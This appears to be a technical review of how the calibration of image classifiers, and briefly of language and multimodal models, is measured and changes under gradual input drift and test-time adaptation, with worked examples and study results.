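Pooled ECE puts the predictions from all levels into the same bins and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy once per bin. Level-averaged ECE is the mean of the ECEs computed separately at each level. Tomani and colleagues pool over their ten levels and then average over perturbation types. Their uncalibrated VGG19 network's score of 0.323 on CIFAR-10, for example, is the mean of nine pooled values, one for each type of geometric perturbation.

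The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a model gives every image a confidence of 0.75, and half of the images are clean:

| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Drifted | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| All together | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Level-averaged ECE is 0.10 and pooled ECE is 0, because the underconfidence on clean images cancels the overconfidence on drifted ones.

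Pooling can hide errors in this way but can't add any. Let D(l, b) be the sum of "confidence minus correct" over the predictions at level l in bin b, let N(l) be the number of predictions at level l, and let N be the total. If all levels use the same bins, then

pooled ECE = (1/N) · Σ_b |Σ_l D(l, b)| ≤ (1/N) · Σ_b Σ_l |D(l, b)| = Σ_l (N(l)/N) · ECE(l)

The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. The right-hand side is the average of the levels' ECE values, weighted by the number of predictions, and with equally large levels it is the plain average. The two sides are equal if the gaps in each bin have the same sign at every level. A model that is overconfident everywhere therefore gets the same score either way, while pooling flatters a model that is underconfident on clean data and overconfident under drift. (With equal-mass bins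 set separately for each level, the bins differ and the inequality can fail.)

*Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at the strongest level. The model's ECE was 5.4% when averaged over the 15 perturbation types and 3.4% when they were pooled. The model, the images and the accuracy of 44.2% were the same in both cases.

Some of that difference probably comes from sampling noise, which inflates averaged ECE more than pooled ECE. Noise pushes ECE upward at every level, so averaging the levels doesn't reduce the error. Pooling reduces it because each bin then holds more predictions.

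Pooled ECE suits a system that receives a mix of clean and damaged images, such as a website where thousands of people upload photographs. Its operator can't tell which level a prediction came from, and only the overall success rate at each confidence matters. With a single camera that slowly gets worse, the model in the example would be right more often than its stated confidence for the first few years and less often afterwards. The early underconfidence doesn't help people who rely on the model later, so level-averaged ECE is the better measure of gradual drift.

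### How common each level is

A plain average over levels assumes that the model will spend equal time at each. Few deployments look like that. A camera that someone cleans every month may produce nearly clean images most of the time and badly blurred ones for a few days a year. If w(l) is the share of predictions expected at level l, the score for such a deployment is

weighted ECE = Σ_l w(l) · ECE(l)

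The weights can reverse a ranking, as in this invented case:

| Level | Share of use | ECE of model A | ECE of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Average with equal weights | | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Average weighted by use | | 0.048 | 0.075 |

Model B wins on the benchmark's plain average, but model A is better for this operator.

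To re-weight pooled ECE, the experimenter has to weight the individual predictions before computing the gap in each bin. In the earlier example, if 80% of the images are clean, accuracy at confidence 0.75 is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.81. Pooled ECE is then 0.06, so the earlier score of 0 depended on an even mix. Level-averaged ECE stays at 0.10 whatever the mix, since both levels are off by the same amount.

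Maintenance records or a sample of old images can give a rough idea of the weights. The weights are still needed when the levels are spaced by a reference model's accuracy, because a deployment is no more likely to spend equal time at each accuracy than at each noise setting. An operator may also want to give a rare level extra weight because mistakes there do more harm. Thick fog is uncommon on most roads, but when it occurs, a car relies heavily on its pedestrian detector's confidence.

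### The worst level and the full curve

If nobody knows the weights, the experimenter can report the highest ECE at any level, which in the table is 0.30 for model A and 0.13 for model B. This score is useful where a single bad period is unacceptable, but it depends on where the designer stopped the scale, so adding one more level of blur could change it greatly. Chance has also probably inflated the largest of 75 noisy values, so a worst-case score needs more images per level than an average does.

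A curve of ECE against severity shows the error at each level and lets readers apply their own weights. Zhang and colleagues give results by level for CoTTA and PAID, two methods that adjust a model while it is in use. Their average ECEs over five levels are nearly equal, at 4.2% for CoTTA and 4.0% for PAID, but PAID has the lower error at level 1 (2.1% against 3.4%) and CoTTA has the lower error at level 5 (5.4% against 7.0%). On this measure, PAID is the better choice for an operator who expects mild drift, and CoTTA is better for one who expects severe drift.

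The curve should come with the signed gap at each level, because averaging signed gaps over levels cancels errors just as pooling does.

How much calibration varies over time matters too. Suppose one model has an ECE of 0.06 every week, while another has 0.02 for six weeks and 0.30 in the seventh. Both average 0.06, but users of the second model would learn to trust it and then be badly misled. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore tracks calibration throughout a deployment and studies how different intervention policies affect both its level and its volatility.

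### Error bars when every level shows the same images

A test set of 1,000 images at ten levels gives 10,000 predictions, but predictions for the same image aren't independent. A network that mistakes a particular cat for a dog on the clean image will probably make the same mistake when the image is slightly blurred, so error bars that treat all 10,000 predictions as independent are too narrow.

For the average of "confidence minus correct" over all levels, the standard error is

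standard error = s · √[(1 + (L − 1)ρ) / (nL)]

where n is the number of images, L is the number of levels, s is the standard deviation for a single prediction, and ρ is the correlation between two levels' results for the same image. With n = 1,000, L = 10, s = 0.45 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. Treating all predictions as independent (ρ = 0) would give 0.45 points. An average gap of one point would then look like more than two standard errors, when it is really less than one.

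ECE has no such simple formula, so its margin of error has to be estimated by bootstrapping. Resampling whole images, each with its predictions for every perturbation type and level, keeps correlated predictions together.

To compare two models, the experimenter evaluates both on the same resamples and looks at the spread of the difference in ECE. The resampled ECE values tend to be somewhat higher than the original because sampling with replacement adds more random gaps between confidence and accuracy, so their spread is more informative than their centre.

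This margin accounts only for the choice of photographs. It doesn't show how much the score would change with 15 other perturbation types, and the large differences between types suggest that the uncertainty from the choice of types is often larger.

*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) contains an extreme case of reuse. Its 200,000-step test of methods that correct probabilities as new labels arrive replays the same 2,000 images 100 times. Runs differ in the order of the data and in random changes to the labels, so the variation between them doesn't measure how much the results would change with another 2,000 images. This is a test of concept shift, because the labels drift while the images stay the same.

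### Drift as a stream

All these scores treat the levels as separate sets of images. This loses no information for a fixed model, because the order of the images doesn't affect its predictions. But many researchers now study test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting to the unlabelled inputs it receives. Each prediction then depends on earlier inputs, so a test has to present drift as a stream.

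The usual stream for ImageNet models joins all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types end to end at their strongest level, for a total of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues found it too short and too uneven to show the long-term outcome of adaptation. It also jumps from one corruption type to the next, whereas real conditions often change gradually, as when rain gives way to sunshine or dust builds up on a lens. They built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to fix these problems.

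Every image in CCC has two perturbations, applied one after the other. Each has a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, giving 21 settings. The 15 perturbation types form 210 ordered pairs, so there are 92,610 combinations of types and severities. Press and colleagues applied each combination to 5,000 photographs and recorded the accuracy of a fixed ResNet-50, which required more than 463 million predictions.

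These measurements let them change the type of damage while holding its difficulty almost constant. A run might begin with Gaussian noise alone, at a severity where the ResNet-50 is right 17% of the time. At each step, the program either lowers the severity of the noise by 0.25 or raises the severity of the next type of damage, say motion blur, by the same amount, whichever keeps the accuracy closer to 17%. When no noise is left, the program begins replacing the blur with a third type.

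The runs vary in difficulty, speed and the order of perturbation types, with three settings for each, which makes 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. The ResNet-50 scores about 34%, 17% and 2% at the three difficulties, and the speeds are 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images per step. The images come from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times per run, although random cropping and flipping make the copies differ.

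Press and colleagues say that a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. The table compares average accuracy on the short stream and on CCC at medium difficulty, always starting from a ResNet-50:

| Method | Short stream | CCC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
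| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA looked stable on the short stream and was more than twice as accurate as the unadapted model, but on CCC its accuracy fell almost to chance. CoTTA was losing accuracy by the end of the short stream but had not yet collapsed. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights, did not collapse with the ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, it was more accurate than the unadapted model on the short stream (44.4% against 40.1%) but less accurate on CCC (38.5% against 42.0%).

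RDumb, Press and colleagues' own baseline, adapts in the same way as ETA but resets to the original weights every 1,000 steps. Resetting works because ETA's accuracy peaks after about 12,500 images and then slowly declines. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still uses CCC as one of four long tests meant to provoke collapse.

CCC measures accuracy, not calibration, but a researcher could easily record confidence too. Because the difficulty is constant, the average confidence of a calibrated, unadapted ResNet-50 should stay near 17% during a medium run, and any drift from that would be an error. But a run can't show whether confidence falls as accuracy falls, because that would require a stream that gets harder.

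Resampling images doesn't give valid error bars for an adapting model, because removing one image would change the later predictions. Instead, the experimenter has to rerun the whole stream in other orders. Results can vary widely between these runs. On the easy version of CCC, one method, SLR, had an accuracy of 22.2% with a spread of 18.4 points between runs.

### Why adaptation raises confidence

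Without labels, a model can't learn from its mistakes, so most adaptation methods use a substitute. Tent, the best known, minimises the entropy of the model's own predictions:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes and zero when one class has all of it. After each batch of images, Tent lowers entropy by changing the scale and shift settings of the network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals in a standard range.

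With two classes, it is easy to see what this does. Let z be the difference between the two logits and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the probability of the first class. Then

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy requires moving z away from zero. If the predicted probability of "dog" is 0.6, the update raises it, and if it is 0.4, the update lowers it. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so the update increases confidence in wrong answers the same way it does in right ones.

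The same effect occurs in models that match images with text. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, found that using entropy minimisation to adjust the text prompt for each image made such models overconfident. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) isolates the effect by looking only at images whose predicted class stayed the same. Accuracy can't change on these images, so any rise in confidence comes from sharpening alone.

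Higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration, because adaptation can also raise accuracy. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, measured both for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-C:

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.4% | 37.4% | 0.190 |
| Tent | 34.2% | 40.5% | 0.064 |
| Tent with the entropy term doubled | 36.6% | 43.9% | 0.073 |
| Tent with MIRA | 37.0% | 39.9% | 0.044 |

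Tent reduced ECE by two thirds because accuracy rose by 16 points and confidence by only three. Much of the gain probably came from a step that doesn't involve entropy, in which Tent recalculates the averages in the normalisation layers from the new images. In Press and colleagues' tests, this step alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the short stream from 18.0% to 31.5%. Doubling the entropy term, which shows the effect of entropy minimisation more clearly, added 2.4 points of accuracy and 3.4 points of confidence.

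MIRA, Kim and colleagues' own method, adds small random changes to the network's last layer and gives less weight to images whose predictions are sensitive to those changes. It also helped on changing streams, lowering ECE from 0.053 to 0.034 when added to CoTTA on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. On one other stream, ECE improved but negative log-likelihood got worse, so the lower ECE did not mean better probabilities overall.

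### Calibration over a long stream

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tracked calibration while Tent adapted a model to CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Calibration error rose steadily to three times its starting value. The noise stayed the same, so the adaptation itself caused the rise. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, which compare Tent with no adaptation. Tent may bring a quick improvement, mostly in accuracy, and then slowly lose it as confidence keeps growing.

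Nam and colleagues also ran a fixed model through 15 perturbation types, one after another. ECE was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images but fluctuated widely in between, and the reliability diagrams for those two sets looked quite different. A single correction fitted in advance can't suit all these conditions.

To test such a correction, they combined temperature scaling, fitted on clean data, with five adaptation methods and three network designs. On CIFAR-100-C, average ECE was 13.8% when the type of perturbation stayed fixed and 44.4% when it changed repeatedly at irregular intervals. The other two datasets did not show this increase. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE was slightly lower on the changing stream (18.3% against 21.9%). The ImageNet-C figures are weak evidence because ten of the twelve are identical for both kinds of stream, which would be unlikely if they came from separate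 runs.

Zhang and colleagues ran the longest of these calibration tests. They tested a vision transformer on the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at the highest severity, with 5,000 images per type, and repeated the cycle ten times without a reset. They computed ECE for each type and averaged the results within each cycle.

| Method | Accuracy, cycle 1 | Accuracy, cycle 10 | ECE, cycle 1 | ECE, cycle 10 |
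|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.2% | 44.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| CoTTA | 45.2% | 45.3% | 7.5% | 36.9% |
| ReCAP | 57.7% | 61.1% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| REM | 60.8% | 61.8% | 8.5% | 13.7% |
| AEA | 54.7% | 0.1% | 21.8% | 99.9% |
| GAIN | 61.9% | 62.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% |

CoTTA's accuracy hardly moved while its calibration error grew fivefold. It would have looked stable on a test that records only accuracy, as CCC does. ReCAP even became more accurate as its calibration got worse. AEA collapsed in the most dangerous way, because with an accuracy of 0.1% and an ECE of 99.9%, the model was almost certain of nearly every wrong answer.

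GAIN, which Zhang and colleagues developed, stayed close to the unadapted model's calibration and was 18 points more accurate. It corrects the network's predictions using running statistics of the images seen so far, without changing the network's weights, and it applies the correction only as far as it estimates that doing so will help. This may be why its errors don't build up, although Zhang and colleagues also had more reason to tune GAIN than any other method.

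ECE alone doesn't show what went wrong with CoTTA. If its confidence was consistently above or consistently below its accuracy, average confidence in the last cycle was either about 82% or about 8%, which would call for opposite remedies. Another method in the study, ROID, has an ECE almost equal to its accuracy (60.7% and 60.8%), as it would if its confidence were about 0.1%, the lowest possible with 1,000 classes. Kim and colleagues measured an average confidence of 52% for ROID on a different network, so the unusual ECE probably comes from how the software scales ROID's outputs. Reporting average confidence beside ECE would have shown whether CoTTA was overconfident or underconfident, and whether ROID's measured confidence was in fact near 0.1%.

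Ten cycles also come to only 750,000 images, as many as in the short stream on which ETA seemed safe. A method that is stable on one set of perturbations can also fail on another. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with perturbations that take depth into account, REM's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 0.1% by the ninth cycle, and its ECE rose from 11.1% to 99.9%.

Anyone monitoring calibration on a data stream also has to account for the number of checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that a daily check at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly raise false alarms within a year. If the daily results are independent and the model's calibration never changes, there will be about 18 false alarms in that year. The paper's monitoring method keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit, however long monitoring continues.

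## How confidence and accuracy change as drift grows

A model that isn't updated during use avoids the runaway confidence that adaptation can cause, but its confidence must still fall as drift lowers its accuracy if it is to stay calibrated. In most graded tests, confidence falls too slowly, which leaves models overconfident. The degree of overconfidence varies greatly between models, and a few become better calibrated for a while as their inputs get worse.

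### Seven methods compared in 2019

Ovadia and colleagues carried out the first large comparison of methods for keeping probabilities reliable under drift. They took an ordinary network as the baseline and tested six alternatives:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on clean data.
- Dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. The network classifies each image many times with different units off, and the method averages the probabilities.
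- Stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for every weight and averages the predictions over random draws from those ranges.
- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI, two cheaper versions that apply the same idea only to the end of the network.
- An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

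The tests covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, newsgroup posts and 37 million online advertising records. In the advertising task, the model predicts whether a user will click, and many of its inputs are categories. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each category with a random one at a set probability, which they raised step by step. This roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time.

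The table shows ECE over all the altered test sets for three of the tasks. Each cell gives the median, followed by the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| SVI | 0.064, 0.187 | – | 0.254, 0.254 |
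| Last-layer dropout | 0.136, 0.292 | 0.071, 0.123 | 0.100, 0.136 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135, 0.275 | 0.106, 0.148 | 0.127, 0.162 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

For every method, accuracy and the quality of the probabilities got worse as severity increased. Temperature scaling helped most when the drift was mild. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by more than half, but a quarter of the altered sets still had an ECE above 0.18. Ensembles performed best on photographs, and on ImageNet their ECE was about a third of the ordinary network's.

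The ranking did not hold everywhere. On the advertising data, the ensemble's ECE was slightly higher than that of a single network, and temperature scaling hurt more than it helped. The ensemble still had the best Brier score there until the perturbation replaced about 60% of the categories, when dropout overtook it. On handwritten digits, SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean data but by far the best Brier score under strong rotation. SVI was very hard to get working on larger problems such as ImageNet, so a method's success on digits is a poor guide to its success on photographs.

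#### Why averaging networks helps

Networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on clean images and disagree on damaged ones. Suppose five networks must choose between "dog" and "cat" for a blurred photograph. Three give "dog" a probability of 0.95 and two give it 0.05. Each network has a confidence of 0.95 in its own answer, but their average probability for "dog" is 0.59.

More generally, if network m gives class k the probability pₘ(k), then for M networks

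maxₖ (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘ(k)

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members, so averaging can never raise confidence. It usually raises accuracy. Both effects reduce overconfidence, but they also tend to make an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident on clean data. This may be why the ensemble did slightly worse than temperature scaling on the mildest CIFAR-10 sets, where its lower quartile was 0.031, compared with 0.022 for temperature scaling.

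An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one network, which could explain its advantage. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The bigger networks were no better calibrated at medium and high severity, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Most of the gain came from the first five networks, although increasing the number to 50 brought some further improvement. Computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, because each one has to process every image.

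### Newer designs lose calibration more slowly

The 2019 photograph tests used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Within two years, researchers had built competitive models that instead cut the image into patches. Vision transformers exchange information between all the patches, and MLP-Mixers do so with simpler layers.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, including new designs and several convolutional ones. They computed ECE with 100 equal-mass bins. They fitted a temperature for each model on a held-out fifth of the clean ImageNet validation images, and excluded the altered versions of those images from the ImageNet-C tests.

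ECE still generally rose with severity, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than for the other model families, both before and after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues concluded that, for some of these models, the loss of accuracy under drift probably matters more in practice than the loss of calibration.

Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, consistent with an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues. Under strong corruption, the larger models were better calibrated in most families, so testing only on clean data would have favoured the wrong model size for drifting inputs. However, the differences in ECE between sizes were small, and such comparisons can depend on how ECE is computed. When Minderer and colleagues tested convolutional models on clean data, using 5,000 bins instead of 15 changed whether the more accurate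 models looked better or worse calibrated.

They also tested how much such small differences matter to someone who can decline uncertain predictions. They compared two convolutional models on clean ImageNet and on a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. One model had an error rate eight percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. When both mistakes and declined cases were penalized, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty at all abstention rates up to 70%. A calibration gap of 0.3, which some models reach under drift, could easily change this result.

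The reason the newer designs do better is less clear. Minderer and colleagues trained one convolutional family on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images before adapting it to ImageNet. After temperature scaling, the clean ECE of one model in that family was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. The amount of data evidently made little difference for that model, and they suspected that the architecture was the reason.

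### Models that start out underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Achim Hekler, Lukas Kuhn and Florian Buettner, 2025) compared three older or more traditional models (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and EVA and BEiT are transformers that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images. The drift test used 19 ImageNet-C corruption types at five severity levels, for a total of 95 altered image sets.

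On clean images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the vision transformer. ConvNeXt was underconfident, and if this was true at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

As the corruption became more severe, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the traditional models rose, as it usually does. The ECE of the newer models fell, even though they became less accurate.

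#### How drift can cancel an error

As inputs drift, confidence may fall, but accuracy usually falls further. This increases calibration error in a model that is already overconfident, but at first reduces it in an underconfident one.

The table shows average confidence minus accuracy for three invented models, with negative values meaning underconfidence. It assumes, for simplicity, that each severity level adds three percentage points to this difference. The last column is the average size of these differences, ignoring their sign.

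| Model on clean data | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident by 5 points | +5 | +8 | +11 | +14 | +17 | +20 | 12.5 |
| Calibrated | 0 | +3 | +6 | +9 | +12 | +15 | 7.5 |
| Underconfident by 9 points | −9 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | 4.5 |

The model with the largest calibration error on clean data has the smallest average error over the whole test. All three models respond to drift identically, but this one starts out the most underconfident, so drift at first reduces its error. If each level raised confidence relative to accuracy by a smaller amount, the error would shrink all the way to level 5, while a larger amount would bring it to zero early and then make the model increasingly overconfident.

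The underconfident model's curve would cross zero on a graph of the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, while the curve for a model whose confidence closely followed its accuracy would stay near zero.

#### When temperature scaling backfires

Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and three more flexible post-hoc methods on a tenth of the clean validation images. On the remaining clean images, the methods worked well for ConvNeXt and its contemporaries, whose low confidence could be raised with one simple adjustment. As drift grew, the methods helped less and then made calibration worse. For EVA, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. The flexible methods' advantage over temperature scaling also narrowed with severity, and for the vision transformer at level 5 the simpler methods did better.

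Two sets of real photographs gave similar results. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 images that researchers gathered later with the original ImageNet procedure, so the shift is moderate. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The post-hoc methods greatly improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. They worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. Calibration improved on both sets for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, and hardly changed on either for the Swin Transformer.

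Even so, the newer models had lower ECE after recalibration than the traditional models under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple post-hoc method, which is sensible when most inputs will be clean. Under severe drift, however, recalibration removes the underconfidence that was offsetting the drift's effect on calibration.

#### What happens in medical images

Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern when they adapted ResNet, ConvNeXt, BEiT and the vision transformer to four kinds of medical image: breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, retinal scans and skin lesion photographs. On clean images, the convolutional models, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Post-hoc calibration worked about as well on skin lesions as on everyday photographs, but less well on the other three datasets.

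The drift test on skin lesion images used 15 types of perturbation, each at five levels. Some were general, such as blur and noise, and others were typical of dermatology images, such as black corners and written characters. In this test, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the error rate for every model design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under drift, while BEiT's ECE increased the least.

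A ConvNeXt can lose its unusual behaviour after further training on about 10,000 medical images, so the architecture can't be the whole cause. Hekler and colleagues point to training, especially the very large collections of similar web images that the newer models learned from. But their vision transformer learned from essentially the same large ImageNet collection as ConvNeXt, and its calibration error on clean images was much smaller. This difference, together with the flat results that Minderer and colleagues got from 300 million images, makes the quantity of data an unlikely explanation. The training recipe seems a more promising one. For instance, some modern recipes paste part of one photograph into another and divide the label between the two, which discourages confidence near 100%. Nobody in these studies varied the recipe while holding everything else fixed.

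### Satellite images and the failure of clean rankings

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They kept the encoders frozen and trained only a simple linear classifier on top of each, a set-up that many organisations use to save money. Eight of the encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on everyday photographs. The last was an untrained baseline with random filters.

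Such tests are rare in this field. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on models for satellite data and found none that reported a calibration measure.

On four classification datasets, clean images gave no reason to prefer either group. The satellite-trained encoders averaged 84.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.034, and the general ones 83.9% and 0.038. The corruptions separated them:

| Corruption | Encoders | ECE at levels 1 to 5 |
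|---|---|---|
| Cloud | satellite-trained | 0.12, 0.29, 0.40, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Cloud | general | 0.09, 0.17, 0.24, 0.32, 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | satellite-trained | 0.29, 0.59, 0.69, 0.73, 0.74 |
| Sensor noise | general | 0.14, 0.28, 0.43, 0.55, 0.55 |
| Motion blur | satellite-trained | 0.05, 0.08, 0.17, 0.26, 0.33 |
| Motion blur | general | 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.14, 0.19 |

The satellite-trained group had the higher ECE in all 15 cases, and the calibration error was nearly always overconfidence. Average accuracy over the 16 encoders fell to 34% at cloud level 3 and 15% at level 5. At level 5 of the other corruptions, it was 8% under sensor noise, close to guessing, and 47% under blur. At the highest cloud level, where cloud covers the whole image, the satellite-trained encoders must still have averaged roughly 70% confidence.

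#### Rankings before and after the damage

To see whether clean results help in choosing an encoder, Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Sixteen encoders form 120 pairs.

| Rankings compared | τ |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and accuracy at cloud level 3 | 0.39 |
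| Clean accuracy and ECE at cloud level 3 | 0.27 |
| Clean ECE and ECE at cloud level 3 | 0.07 |
| ECE at cloud level 3 and ECE at cloud level 5 | 0.72 |

A τ of 0.07 means that about 64 pairs kept their order and 56 switched, which is little better than chance. The ranking at level 3 predicted the ranking at level 5 well, so a buyer would learn far more from one moderately cloudy test than from a more precise clean one. With only 16 encoders, each value of τ is uncertain, but agreement with the clean ranking faded as severity increased under all three corruptions.

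This seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, who found that the model families with the best calibration on clean ImageNet were also the best calibrated on several shifted datasets. Their families differed widely in age and accuracy, from AlexNet to the largest vision transformers. The 16 encoders here had clean ECE values between 0.020 and 0.064. Three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, where chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.02, so part of the clean ranking was probably noise. Clean results can distinguish good families from bad ones without reliably ranking similar models.

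#### A possible reason for the satellite encoders' overconfidence

A linear classifier's only input is the encoder's output, so if that output hardly changes when the image gets worse, the confidence can't change much either. Lehmann and colleagues compared the structure of the encoders' outputs for clean and damaged images on a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged. The average was about 0.82 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for the general ones. The most dangerous mistakes, in which the output had moved more than usual and the answer was wrong with confidence above 0.9, made up 14% of predictions for the satellite-trained group and 6% for the general group.

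One satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, doesn't fit this pattern. Its output was nearly as stable as that of its group, but it was the least overconfident encoder of all. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. General encoders are often trained on blurred and recoloured images, while most satellite encoders are trained mainly on cropped, flipped or partly masked ones, so the difference between the groups may simply reflect the general group's greater exposure to damaged images. Retraining the same architecture on each kind of data with the same recipe would show whether the data itself causes the difference.

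Clouds can't explain the gap, even though many developers remove cloudy scenes from satellite training data, because it also appears under blur and noise.

#### Four remedies that fell short

The linear set-up makes it cheap to try remedies, and Lehmann and colleagues tried four on the classification datasets.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, barely changed the group averages. At cloud level 3, ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for satellite-trained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general ones.

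The effect of ensembling varied by encoder. An ensemble of five classifiers lowered OLMo-Base's ECE by 0.093 at cloud level 3 and by 0.182 at level 5. It lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.026 at level 3 but raised it by 0.027 at level 5, and it hardly changed ECE for several general encoders. This is a weaker kind of ensemble than the ten separately trained networks Ovadia and colleagues used. All five classifiers share one frozen encoder, so they receive the same features for a cloudy image and have much less opportunity to disagree. Lehmann and colleagues also trained the ensemble members with a different optimiser from the single classifier, which may account for some of the change in ECE.

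A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many possible decision functions and so is less confident where they disagree, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. But its ECE on clean images was 0.108, three times that of the linear classifier. It seems to have lowered confidence on all images, not just the degraded ones.

Abstention failed because the mistakes were too confident. On clean images, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence improves accuracy on the rest. Under heavy cloud and noise that gain shrank to nothing, and for a few encoders it became negative. The excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which measures how badly confidence ranks right and wrong answers, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3. (Under sensor noise it fell again at the highest levels, but only because almost every answer was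 wrong by then, which leaves little to rank.)

These results apply to frozen encoders with a small classifier on top. Training the whole network for the task could change them.

### Language and multimodal models

A language model's confidence can be measured in two ways, which often give different results. A program can read the probability the model assigns to its answer, or a user can ask the model how sure it is and get a number in its reply.

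On ordinary, undamaged tasks, models are usually overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found in a preregistered study that commercial models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average.

*Know What You do not Know* (2025) applied the ImageNet-C approach to models that answer questions about images. It tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all long superseded, with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five levels of severity. The models answered easy questions, hard questions and counting problems, and stated their confidence in words. Accuracy fell as the corruption became more severe, but stated confidence did not fall with it, so ECE rose. Overconfidence was worst in counting. Calibration improved when a model refused to answer questions about badly distorted images, because it would almost certainly have got them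 wrong. Gemini 2.5, a later model, shows the same weakness in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*.

For text, the most carefully graded test is *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026). It contains 4,200 triplets of French inputs, covering seven task types and three kinds of writing variation at two strengths. The stronger version builds on the weaker one.

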